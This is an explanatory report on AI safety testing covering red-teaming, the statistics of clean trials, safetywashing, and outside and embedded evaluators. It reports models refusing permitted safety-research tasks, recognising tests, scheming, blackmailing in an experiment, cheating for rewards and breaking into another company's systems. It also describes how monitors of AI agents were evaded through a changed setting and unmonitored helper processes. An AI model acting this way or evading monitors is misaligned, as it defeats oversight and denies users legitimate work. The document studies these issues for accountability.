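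The checklist also has drawbacks. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that filling it in takes time that small evaluators may need for testing. Developers could also complete it mechanically, as model-building software did with the environmental sections on Hugging Face. And nobody can tell from a completed card whether its contents are true. Staufer and colleagues reply that other fields also get false reports and handle them through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action, which are possible only once a claim is in writing.

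## Is safety testing assurance or theater?

A truthful and complete test report can still leave readers more confident than they should be. Critics who call safety testing theater usually mean one of three things. Some think people use "red-teaming" too loosely for the term to support companies' claims. Some accept that a test was serious but think passing it proves little. Others think companies test mainly to look responsible and to influence the rules they will have to follow. A company may deserve only one of these criticisms, and answering one rarely answers the others.

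### One word for many activities

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined what people were doing when they said they were red-teaming. They began with six exercises that the organizers had described publicly: Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's test of GPT-4, DeepMind's test of its Gopher model, Anthropic's tests of two versions of Claude, and the DEF CON contest.

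The six had little else in common. Anthropic had specialists examine one version of Claude for dangers to national security, while other organizers told testers to look for harmful behavior of any kind. DeepMind had a language model write the attacks on Gopher. Two developers tested for six or seven months before release, but crowd workers and conference visitors got 30 to 50 minutes for each task. With so little time, people mostly looked for harms that were easy to produce, so the harder ones may have gone untested.

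The organizers also varied widely in what they disclosed. They published examples of harmful answers in only three cases, and in one of those Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks. Nobody published the full cost. None of the exercises stopped a release, and when developers said they had reduced a problem, Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether that was true.

The researchers then sorted 104 papers on red-teaming and jailbreaking. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that the researchers thought nobody would accept in any setting, such as leaking private information. Fourteen covered both, and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues consider the emphasis on disputed harms a mistake, partly because developers who train hard against them can end up with a chatbot that refuses to explain how to buy a can of Coke.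 But their division is less clear-cut than the count suggests. They put material for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) among the harms nobody would accept, yet security teams write such messages to test their own colleagues.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater", a criticism of what companies claim for the method. They relied only on public information, and they accept that companies may use red-teaming well in private.

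Their own cases also supply a good reply, since in every one red-teamers found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Red-teaming can find real problems without a settled definition. But someone who reads in a press release that a company red-teamed its model doesn't know what the testers examined, just as a buyer told only that a car was inspected doesn't know whether anyone looked at the brakes.

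To make such statements more informative, Feffer and colleagues wrote questions for organizers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover, for example, which version of the model people will test, how much risk is acceptable, whether testers have the resources a real attacker would have, and who has to fix the problems found. Staufer and colleagues' audit cards cover some of the same information.

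Organizations have standardized only parts of red-teaming since 2024. Even companies experienced in red-teaming had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology for concrete advice, but Trump's repeal of Biden's order ended the requirement to report tests that followed the agency's guidelines. China's 2025 standard is more specific. The practitioners Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed agreed on what a report should contain, but the field has no common format. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) still find little consensus about which evaluations suit which purpose. An organization can now adopt an existing list of risks or minimum number of test questions, but outside China it mostly decides for itself who tests, for how long, and which results are bad enough to matter.

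### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Even a precisely defined test that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a company tries its chatbot 3,000 times and never gets a harmful answer. Assume that the trials are a fair sample of what users do, that no trial depends on another, and that the judge makes no mistakes. A chatbot that failed an average of once in every 1,000 uses would get through 3,000 trials without a failure about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chatbot's failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure.

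If people use the chatbot 10 million times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the company can't tell from this test. To bring the upper limit down to ten failures a day, it would need about three million clean trials.

The company can do better by testing one danger at a time. If all 3,000 trials are requests for diet advice from people with eating disorders, and users make 20,000 such requests a day, the limit is 20 bad answers a day. The company can also keep checking random conversations after release, when it has far more than any test could supply. But neither method helps much with a failure nobody has thought to look for.

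The assumptions can fail too. If every trial is a single message, the test can't rule out failures that appear only in long conversations. The trials also have to be independent. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so 3,000 prompts may be 120 ideas in 25 versions each. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains the usual correction, which comes from survey statistics. If the results within each group of 25 are even slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), the 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones. The limit rises to about 1 in 290, or 34,000 failures a day.

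Kaur uses Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 to show how hard this can be to judge from outside. Anthropic collected five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model gave an answer worse than a standard refusal on four of them. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were worse, so readers can't work out how often a user would get a bad one.

### What a safety benchmark can distinguish

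Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, mainly wants to know how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The July 2026 preprint compares two possible models, one that fails at some rate p and one that fails half as often. After n clean trials, the odds that the company has the worse model shrink by this factor:

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

Clean answers to all 520 prompts in AdvBench are good evidence against the worse model if it fails once in 100 tries, but almost no evidence if it fails once in 1,000. In the first case, the factor is about 0.07, so someone who started out thinking the two models equally likely should now see only a 7% chance that the company has the worse one. In the second case, the factor is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50% to about 44%.

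The last column of this table gives Kaur's figures for a cautious regulator who also starts from even odds and thinks releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

| How often the worse model fails | Chance that it passes all 520 prompts | Clean trials the regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 914 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 9,203 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 92,096 |

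Kaur applied this reasoning to eight widely used test sets, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. Six are large enough to have at least a 95% chance of catching a failure in a model that fails once in 100 tries. None is large enough to do this for a model that fails once in 1,000 tries, which takes about 3,000 prompts. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. If an old version fails once in 100 tries and a new one fails half as often, a company would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With AdvBench, its chance would be 23%.

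For much rarer dangers, Kaur thinks companies should stop enlarging their test sets and look for other evidence. If the worse model fails less than about once in 72,000 tries, even 100,000 trials without a failure won't halve the odds that the company has that model. Help with a biological weapon might be this rare, but Kaur doesn't claim that it is, because hardly anyone has measured such rates.

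Kaur wrote the paper partly to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, a view Kaur calls "an overcorrection". Medicine had a similar problem when the thalidomide disaster showed that finding no side effects in small drug trials proved little. Regulators kept the trials but began to require ones large enough to support a claim of safety.

The paper's oddest result is that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one failure when the goal is to tell two models' failure rates apart. If the worse model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, a clean test of 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong. A single failure also favors the better model, because the worse one would fail about five times. This result is only about comparing failure rates, so it gives a company no reason to dismiss a single answer that could kill someone.

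Kaur acknowledges that the arithmetic is old, and anyone can check it. The failure rates are less certain because Kaur had to assume them. Two of the eight test sets also measure something other than harmful answers, such as whether a model refuses harmless questions. These details don't change the general conclusion that the common test sets are big enough for frequent failures but much too small for rare ones.

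### Would an unsafe model's report read any differently?

If a company released a deceptive model after wrongly convincing itself that the model was safe, the system card would probably list the same tests and good results as the card for a safe model. If readers couldn't tell the two cards apart, the good results would not be evidence against deception.

Kaur's method makes this precise. A red team's failure to break a model is evidence of safety only if the team would have been more likely to break an unsafe one. In Kaur's invented example, one team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, while another breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. Someone who starts at even odds that a model is unsafe should lower that chance to 10% after one failed campaign by the first team, but only to 40% after one by the second. Both teams could advertise the same 90% success rate. Kaur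 also warns that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each responding to the model's last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred.

If a model recognized tests and behaved well in them, the two success rates would be equal, and the red team's failure would not be evidence of safety. Repeated testing is also a problem, because developers test many versions during training and release one that does well. If a company tested 20 versions that each failed once in 1,000 uses, and gave each 3,000 independent trials, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one version showed no failures, and the company could truthfully publish that version's perfect record.

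Developers can partly answer the concern that a model is deceiving its testers. They see the earlier versions as well as the final one, and a deceptive model would have had to hide its behavior throughout training without a slip. A company can also test separately whether a model is capable of that much concealment. These arguments are reasonable, but they get weaker as models get better at recognizing tests, and outsiders can't judge them unless the company publishes the results for the earlier versions.

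A company can give a better answer by building a model with a known flaw, giving it to the red team without disclosing the flaw, and reporting how often the team finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often testers succeed against them. If a team found the planted flaw nine times out of ten and then found nothing in the model up for release, an unsafe model's card would probably look different, at least for flaws like the planted one. Even then, a model that behaves differently when its inputs look like a test would make the team seem more effective than it is.

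### Borrowing words from safety engineers

The complaint about reputation and influence often starts with the words companies use to describe their tests, which engineers also use for nuclear plants and aircraft. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, object that AI companies have changed what these words mean. They call this "safety revisionism".

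Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is the safety case. In engineering, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Elected representatives, regulators and experts first settle how much risk the public should bear. Engineers then use the safety case to argue that the system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped invent risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West say Google DeepMind reverses this order by using a safety case to set its target.

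They make a similar point about red-teaming, which in computer security is meant to show whether an organization can notice and respond to an attack. They think what AI companies do is closer to stress testing in safety engineering, in which engineers try extreme inputs against requirements for a specific use. A general chatbot has no specific use, so it has no such requirements to meet. Aviation authorities, for comparison, certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

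Engineers also grade the reliability of safety systems on a four-level scale. A level 3 system may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and a level 4 system at most once in 10,000. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 trials without a failure to meet the minimum for level 3, and 30,000 for level 4. The comparison is loose, because a chatbot isn't an emergency shutdown system. But engineers know which level a system needs before they test it, while AI companies usually choose their own limits.

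Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is strongest for the military systems and critical infrastructure they write about. A red team that spends a month trying to get a language model to produce insults learns nothing about whether the model can identify military targets. The argument is weaker for a shopping assistant, which hardly needs the safety methods of a nuclear plant. Their evidence is largely companies' published policies, which are better evidence that the words have changed meaning than that the new meanings mislead officials. The term "red-teaming" had already moved from war games to computer security before AI companies adopted it, so a change of meaning isn't by itself a sign of bad faith.

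### How testing shapes regulation

In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025), security-studies scholars at Charles University in Prague, try to explain why governments accept companies' safety claims. They start with the limits of safety training and red-teaming. A developer trains a chatbot on people's rankings of its answers, red-teams it to find what the training missed, and trains it again. This can't give governments the guarantee they want, because no number of repetitions will cover every possible input, just as programmers can't test every path through a complicated piece of software. Users who can retrain a model can also undo its safety training with fewer than 100 examples.

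Spelda and Stritecky think companies fill this gap with routines and announcements. They draw on the political scientist Didier Bigo, who studied how people become authorities on dangers such as migration and terrorism by running the routines that manage them. In AI, companies admit that their methods have shortcomings, announce research to address them, and keep testing in the meantime. On this account, red-teaming had already changed how officials thought about AI safety by the time Biden included it in his 2023 order.

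The evidence for this last step is weak. Companies were red-teaming before the order, and the order featured red-teaming, but Spelda and Stritecky present no interviews with officials or drafts of the order that would connect the two. They also write that the order accepted alignment and red-teaming as sufficient for safety. This seems to conflict with the order itself, which combined red-teaming with other safeguards. Their description of red-teaming as theater comes from Feffer and colleagues, so it isn't a separate finding.

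They also set a very high bar by asking for guarantees, which nobody can give for an airliner either. More usefully, they recommend small models built for one job, such as the one LinkedIn uses to match candidates with vacancies, because testers could cover much more of what such a model does. This would not provide the testing they want for general chatbots, but many companies that buy a general model need it for only one job.

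Abdu and Jacobs, at the University of Michigan, look at a different word, "standards". In most industries, a standard is an agreed way of doing something technical. Experts negotiate it, a recognized body approves it, and evaluators then check whether a product meets it. In AI, companies write the evaluations first, and governments treat them as if they were the standard, so companies can choose the evaluations that suit them. Abdu and Jacobs also think a company that writes a test for child safety or election misinformation starts to look like an authority on child safety or elections.

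Abdu and Jacobs give the example of testimony that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of airplanes and cars, and asked for money to develop it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation and keeping industry experts at the center of it. The testimony may have had that effect, but it was also accurate. Feffer and colleagues and Kaur, who are not defenders of the companies, reached much the same conclusion about the state of the science.

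Formal standards wouldn't remove companies' influence. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that companies have long been accused of dominating ordinary standards, and that from around the 1980s small groups of firms began writing their own to avoid slower negotiations. But the International Organization for Standardization has voting rules, a required balance of interests and a procedure for handling objections, none of which is available to someone who objects to a company's private evaluation.

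### Safetywashing

Companies can also gain a better reputation for safety without doing any safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) is named after the practice of presenting general improvements in ability as progress on safety. The researchers compared scores on safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores had a strong positive correlation with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training.

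Suppose a company's new model makes fewer factual errors than the old one, and the company reports this as a safety improvement. If larger models always make fewer errors, the company would have got the same result by building a larger model and doing no safety work, so the better score is weak evidence that its safety work was effective.

Users still benefit, though, because someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose is safer with a model that gets the dose right, whatever the reason. So a benchmark that correlates strongly with general ability can still help a customer who wants to know whether a product is reliable. But it is a poor measure of whether safety research is keeping up, because a more capable model can also do more damage. The researchers want the field to reserve the word "safety" for goals that it can show, by measurement, to be distinct from general ability. They found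 that safetywashing is possible on many benchmarks, but they did not show how often companies do it.

### Does it matter whether anyone means to deceive?

Most of these critics don't claim that companies set out to deceive anyone. Khlaaf and Myers West write that AI's promoters may have weakened engineering principles "purposely or inadvertently". The sociologists who described AI safety as a trading zone argued that vague words are common in new fields and can even be useful.

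A company can want to reassure people and still test well. Engine makers want airlines to trust their engines, and they test them by firing birds into them. Microsoft's red team wrote a paper that was good for the company's image, and it also gave away PyRIT, its tool for red-teaming AI systems. Wanting to look safe can lead a company to fund better testing, since a chatbot that fails in public is bad publicity. The desire to reassure people becomes a problem when it affects which tests a company runs or which results it publishes.

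A test can be theater without any deceit. A customer who trusts a weak test is just as badly off even if the tester believed in it too. The auditors Michael Power described were mostly sincere, but they still reassured the public by checking paperwork. This makes it easier for outsiders to judge whether a test is theater, because they can't see a company's motives but can often see what it tested and published.

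### Signs that a reader can check

Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) warned in *Red Teaming AI* that red-teaming could become "a mere rubber stamp for industry's products". To prevent this, they wanted it to be concrete, transparent and independent. They also worried that vague tests let companies control how they are held accountable. Their advice, the questions from Feffer and colleagues, and Kaur's reporting rules can help readers decide what to look for in a company's documents.

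| What to look for | Suggests assurance | Suggests theater |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The company names the use, the users and the likely attackers | It says only that it red-teamed the model |
| Limit | It stated beforehand what result would be too risky | It decides afterwards that the result is acceptable |
| Numbers | It gives the failures, the number of separate trials and the limit they support | It says that testers saw no harmful answers |
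| Testers' skill | It reports how often they found a known flaw | It reports how many there were |
| Gaps | It lists dangers that nobody tested | It lists only the tests it ran |
| Repairs | It tries new attacks on the repaired model and reports the results | It says that it has reduced the problem |
| Progress | Its scores improve more than a bigger model's would anyway | Its scores rise with general ability |

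A company could provide some of these signs with almost no effort. It already knows how many prompts it used and how many answers failed, and publishing those totals wouldn't help an attacker. Yet in Kaur's preliminary check of nine public documents about leading models, including the GPT-4o card, only one result came with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

Readers can still misjudge a company's testing from its report. A company may test well but write bad reports, which is why Feffer and colleagues limited their criticism to public claims. Another may fill in every row of the table but test for the wrong dangers. Results that embarrass a company are more convincing than a complete table, because the company had a reason to leave them out.

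Kaur would also have companies replace "we saw no harmful outputs" with an upper bound on the likely failure rate. After 520 clean trials, they could say that the rate is probably below 1 in 174. For dangers too rare to measure this way, a company should write that clean results can't rule them out and name the other evidence it relied on. A company that did this would admit a limit that its rivals don't mention, and a customer comparing the documents might well choose a rival.

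## Do outside evaluators make the testing more credible?

Even when a company publishes exact failure rates and admits the gaps in its testing, readers have to trust that its account is accurate. The company can address this by letting an outside evaluator, such as a nonprofit or a government institute, test the model too. Outside evaluators have found serious flaws that companies missed. But the company usually chooses the evaluator, decides what it may see and for how long, and has some control over what it publishes. Readers need to know these terms to judge how much to trust the result.

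### How an outside evaluation is arranged

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer agrees to or commissions them. Even government institutes need the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute as voluntary.

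The developer then decides what the evaluator can use. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. Its testers included METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research. Evaluators have typically sent prompts to such a version from their own offices and read the answers, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). This shows them how the model behaves, but not how the company trained it, what its staff use it for, or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

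The developer also sets the timetable. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers demanding results almost immediately. An evaluator that gets a model a week before launch can run its standard tests but has little time to investigate anything odd.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm the company's claims about critical safety matters or add evidence to them. This gives the evaluator a clear job, but it also means the company has already chosen the claims.

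If the developer pays, the evaluator has a reason to please it. An evaluator that uses its own money avoids this problem but still needs the developer to give it access.

Contracts differ in who controls publication. Reuters described one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, 2026). Such a rule is normal in business, but the confidential information can easily include facts about a dangerous model.

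### A search for sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026, is a good example of what evaluators can learn mainly from a model's behavior. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, for example by doing a task badly on purpose. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They could read the Anthropic models' full written reasoning, but not GPT-5's.

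Souly and colleagues built their test on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model examines another. The examining model reads a description of a scenario and then plays everything the tested model deals with, including the user who gives instructions and the computer that responds to its commands. If the tested model refuses to help or suspects a test, the examiner can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. The examiner was Sonnet 4.5 throughout, so in some runs it examined itself.

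In ordinary Petri runs, the examiner often invented suspiciously convenient tools or gave replies that looked fake. To make the setting more believable, the researchers imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, as it might work inside Anthropic. They worked out which tools the public version had by intercepting its requests to Anthropic's servers, but they still had to guess what the internal version looked like.

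Each scenario combined four choices:

- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or making it better at math
- the task, such as writing training data or summarizing experiments
- whether the model under study was the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user

The researchers changed one choice at a time so they could see which ones made a difference. If a model had sabotaged only work that would alter the model itself, for instance, they would have had evidence of a motive.

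The researchers found no sabotage. An AI judge flagged a small share of the runs, but people who reviewed flagged runs concluded that the judge had been wrong. Usually the model had made a poor choice for an understandable reason. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research meant to reduce a model's independence. Sometimes they objected that a model should be able to report wrongdoing, or that it should not help to train itself. Overall, they refused just as often when the research would change the model itself as when it would not. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the researchers format text for the study because the text described tests for deception. Open refusals can be a nuisance, but they are not sabotage because the user knows about them.

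Souly and colleagues call the results "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage safety research. They note that a model might do so only when it was confident it would not be caught, or in response to a trigger they had not tried. They tested a limited set of scenarios and did not test for other kinds of sabotage, such as planting flaws in ordinary code.

The way they looked for sabotage has another limit. They had no confirmed case to tune the judge on, which they say made tuning difficult, so nobody knows how much sabotage it would miss. People reviewed the runs that the judge flagged and may never have seen a subtle case that it passed. Testing the judge on a model trained to sabotage would have been a useful check. Charnock and colleagues describe something similar at Anthropic, where a model had a strong tendency to seek rewards by cheating. The company's automated tests did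 not detect severe misalignment in it, although it readily joined in a simulated cyberattack.

### When a model suspects a test

If a model recognizes a test, it may behave better than it would in real work. Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but this is weak evidence because the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. The lower figures for Opus 4.5 are also only partly reassuring, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

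They also asked models directly to tell tests from real work. The real work came from their own colleagues' sessions with Claude Code, and the examiner recreated the same tasks in simulation. Most models did no better than guessing. The best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing, but the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from the colleagues' sessions, often because the scenarios involved more sensitive matters.

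Souly and colleagues think suspicion caused by a fake-looking setting matters more than suspicion caused by the task. A model that became suspicious whenever someone asked it to alter another model's values would be just as suspicious when the request was real, so its behavior in the test could still be a fair guide to its real behavior. This is a good argument if the real tasks are like the test tasks. The institute couldn't check that, because the only real work it had for comparison was its staff's ordinary coding. Anthropic presumably has records of sensitive research its models have done, and an evaluator with access to those records could make the right comparison.

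The institute had itself criticized this kind of test in a July 2025 report, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* It complained that many tests for scheming (secretly working against people's wishes) relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. The article describes an experiment in which researchers got Claude Opus 4 to threaten to expose a fictional manager's affair. They had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options. Aengus Lynch, who led the work, defended using a deliberately shocking demonstration to teach people about the risk.

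The 2026 case study does have control conditions, and they showed how much an examiner can shape the results. The examiner's original instructions were to get the model to sabotage the task without the user noticing. Given harmless research, the examiner sometimes twisted the task, for example by turning a project on math skills into one that trained a model to do pupils' homework for them. When the researchers removed this pressure, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but Opus 4.5 refused slightly more.

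### Levels of assurance

The institute's researchers could say a lot about how four models behaved, but little about the companies that made them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to examine the companies as well. They argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. More openness can't solve this alone, because some details should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. Financial auditors handle the same problem by examining confidential records and publishing a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

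Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which outsiders use a company's confidential information to verify its claims about safety and security and to judge its practices. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would look at the company's computers, staff and decision-making as well as its models, because a company can test a model carefully and still let someone steal it or let it do damage inside the company before release.

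Since audits can be shallow or deep, they also propose four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What an auditor could offer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of what outside evaluators do now, relying heavily on what the company provides | Recommended for all leading-edge AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
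| AAL-3 | More confidence than AAL-2, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough confidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The UK case study would probably rank near the bottom of this scale because it examined particular models rather than the company's practices. Even the top level covers only deception by the company, and a model that had fooled its developer might also fool the auditor.

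An assurance level is useful because it is attached to the audit's conclusion, so readers can tell a clean audit at AAL-1 from one at AAL-4. But they may remember only that the company passed, just as some remembered only OpenAI's "medium" rating for persuasion. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to lapse once its assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major change to the model. They propose a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees US accounting firms.

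Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of testing and would gain from more of it. That makes the oversight body more important, but it isn't a reason to reject the proposal.

### Working inside the company

Charnock and colleagues focus on the access outside evaluators get. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with much the same access as employees doing similar work. They can talk to staff, read internal documents and test the company's live systems.

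In March 2026, a staff member from the outside evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR found that changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as though it came from somewhere else, so the monitor was much less likely to check it. Because of a separate bug, the system did not monitor the helpers that agents had started. METR called the problem with the setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An evaluator who could only send prompts from outside the company would almost certainly have missed it.

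METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

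These visits are the best evidence that outside evaluators improve testing, because the evaluators found specific flaws that the companies' own staff had missed. But OpenAI learned much more from its evaluators than the public did.

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Developers would have to give a reason for refusing a request for information. They could remove sensitive details from the reports but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious disputes would go to the board.

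Continuous access would also help when models recognize that they are being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, in which the model's written remarks about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one part of its training. They also warn that a model can show signs of scheming partway through training and then stop showing them. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't distinguish such a model from one that never schemed.

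Companies have reasons to hesitate about using outside evaluators. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets, and a court can demand their notes. After a data breach at Capital One, a judge ordered the bank to hand over a report by its own security consultant. Charnock and colleagues take most of their remedies for these problems from banking and nuclear safety. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices and can read a bank's systems but not change them. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

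One of their suggestions, meant to ease companies' fears about reputation, is that a contract could let the developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This would weaken their other suggestions, because if companies withdrew after bad results, the public would mostly see evaluations that had gone well. The contract would at least have to let the evaluators announce that the company had withdrawn.

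### The dispute over publishing

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI used the phrase "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose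 whether it had made major removals.

Both companies say they are protecting trade secrets, but a trade secret can also matter for safety. For example, how a company rewards its model during training could be valuable to a rival and also explain why the model cheats.

Developers can also influence a report without censoring it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned two days but needed six, and got a more complete set of records only on their last visit. OpenAI removed nonpublic information from their report, and the evaluators adjusted its emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that their choices reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators in after serious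 incidents. This unusually frank admission suggests that evaluators may soften a report so that other companies will invite them in, even when nobody has ordered them to.

Financial ties create a similar pressure. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

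Anthropic also agreed to give six embedded METR researchers employee-level access in October. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from computer-security firms. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the access as the oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading, and noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Six people may be enough to examine one monitoring system, but they probably can't vouch for a whole company.

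### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | One limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | OpenAI approves in advance the employees it may freely question |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest training run by trial and error | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
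| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The terms of outside evaluations vary considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

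Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under, and the blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something, though they might not learn what the employee said.

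Critics compared the pilots with what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read Slack, where employees message each other. She thought only two of the four could really talk to staff, who are best placed to point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators could ask to speak to more people.

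Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual evaluators too. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI. Approving inspectors is less unusual than it sounds, since countries must consent to the individual inspectors who check their nuclear material. Bank inspectors also work within an agreed scope, but the bigger difference is that a bank can't call off its inspection.

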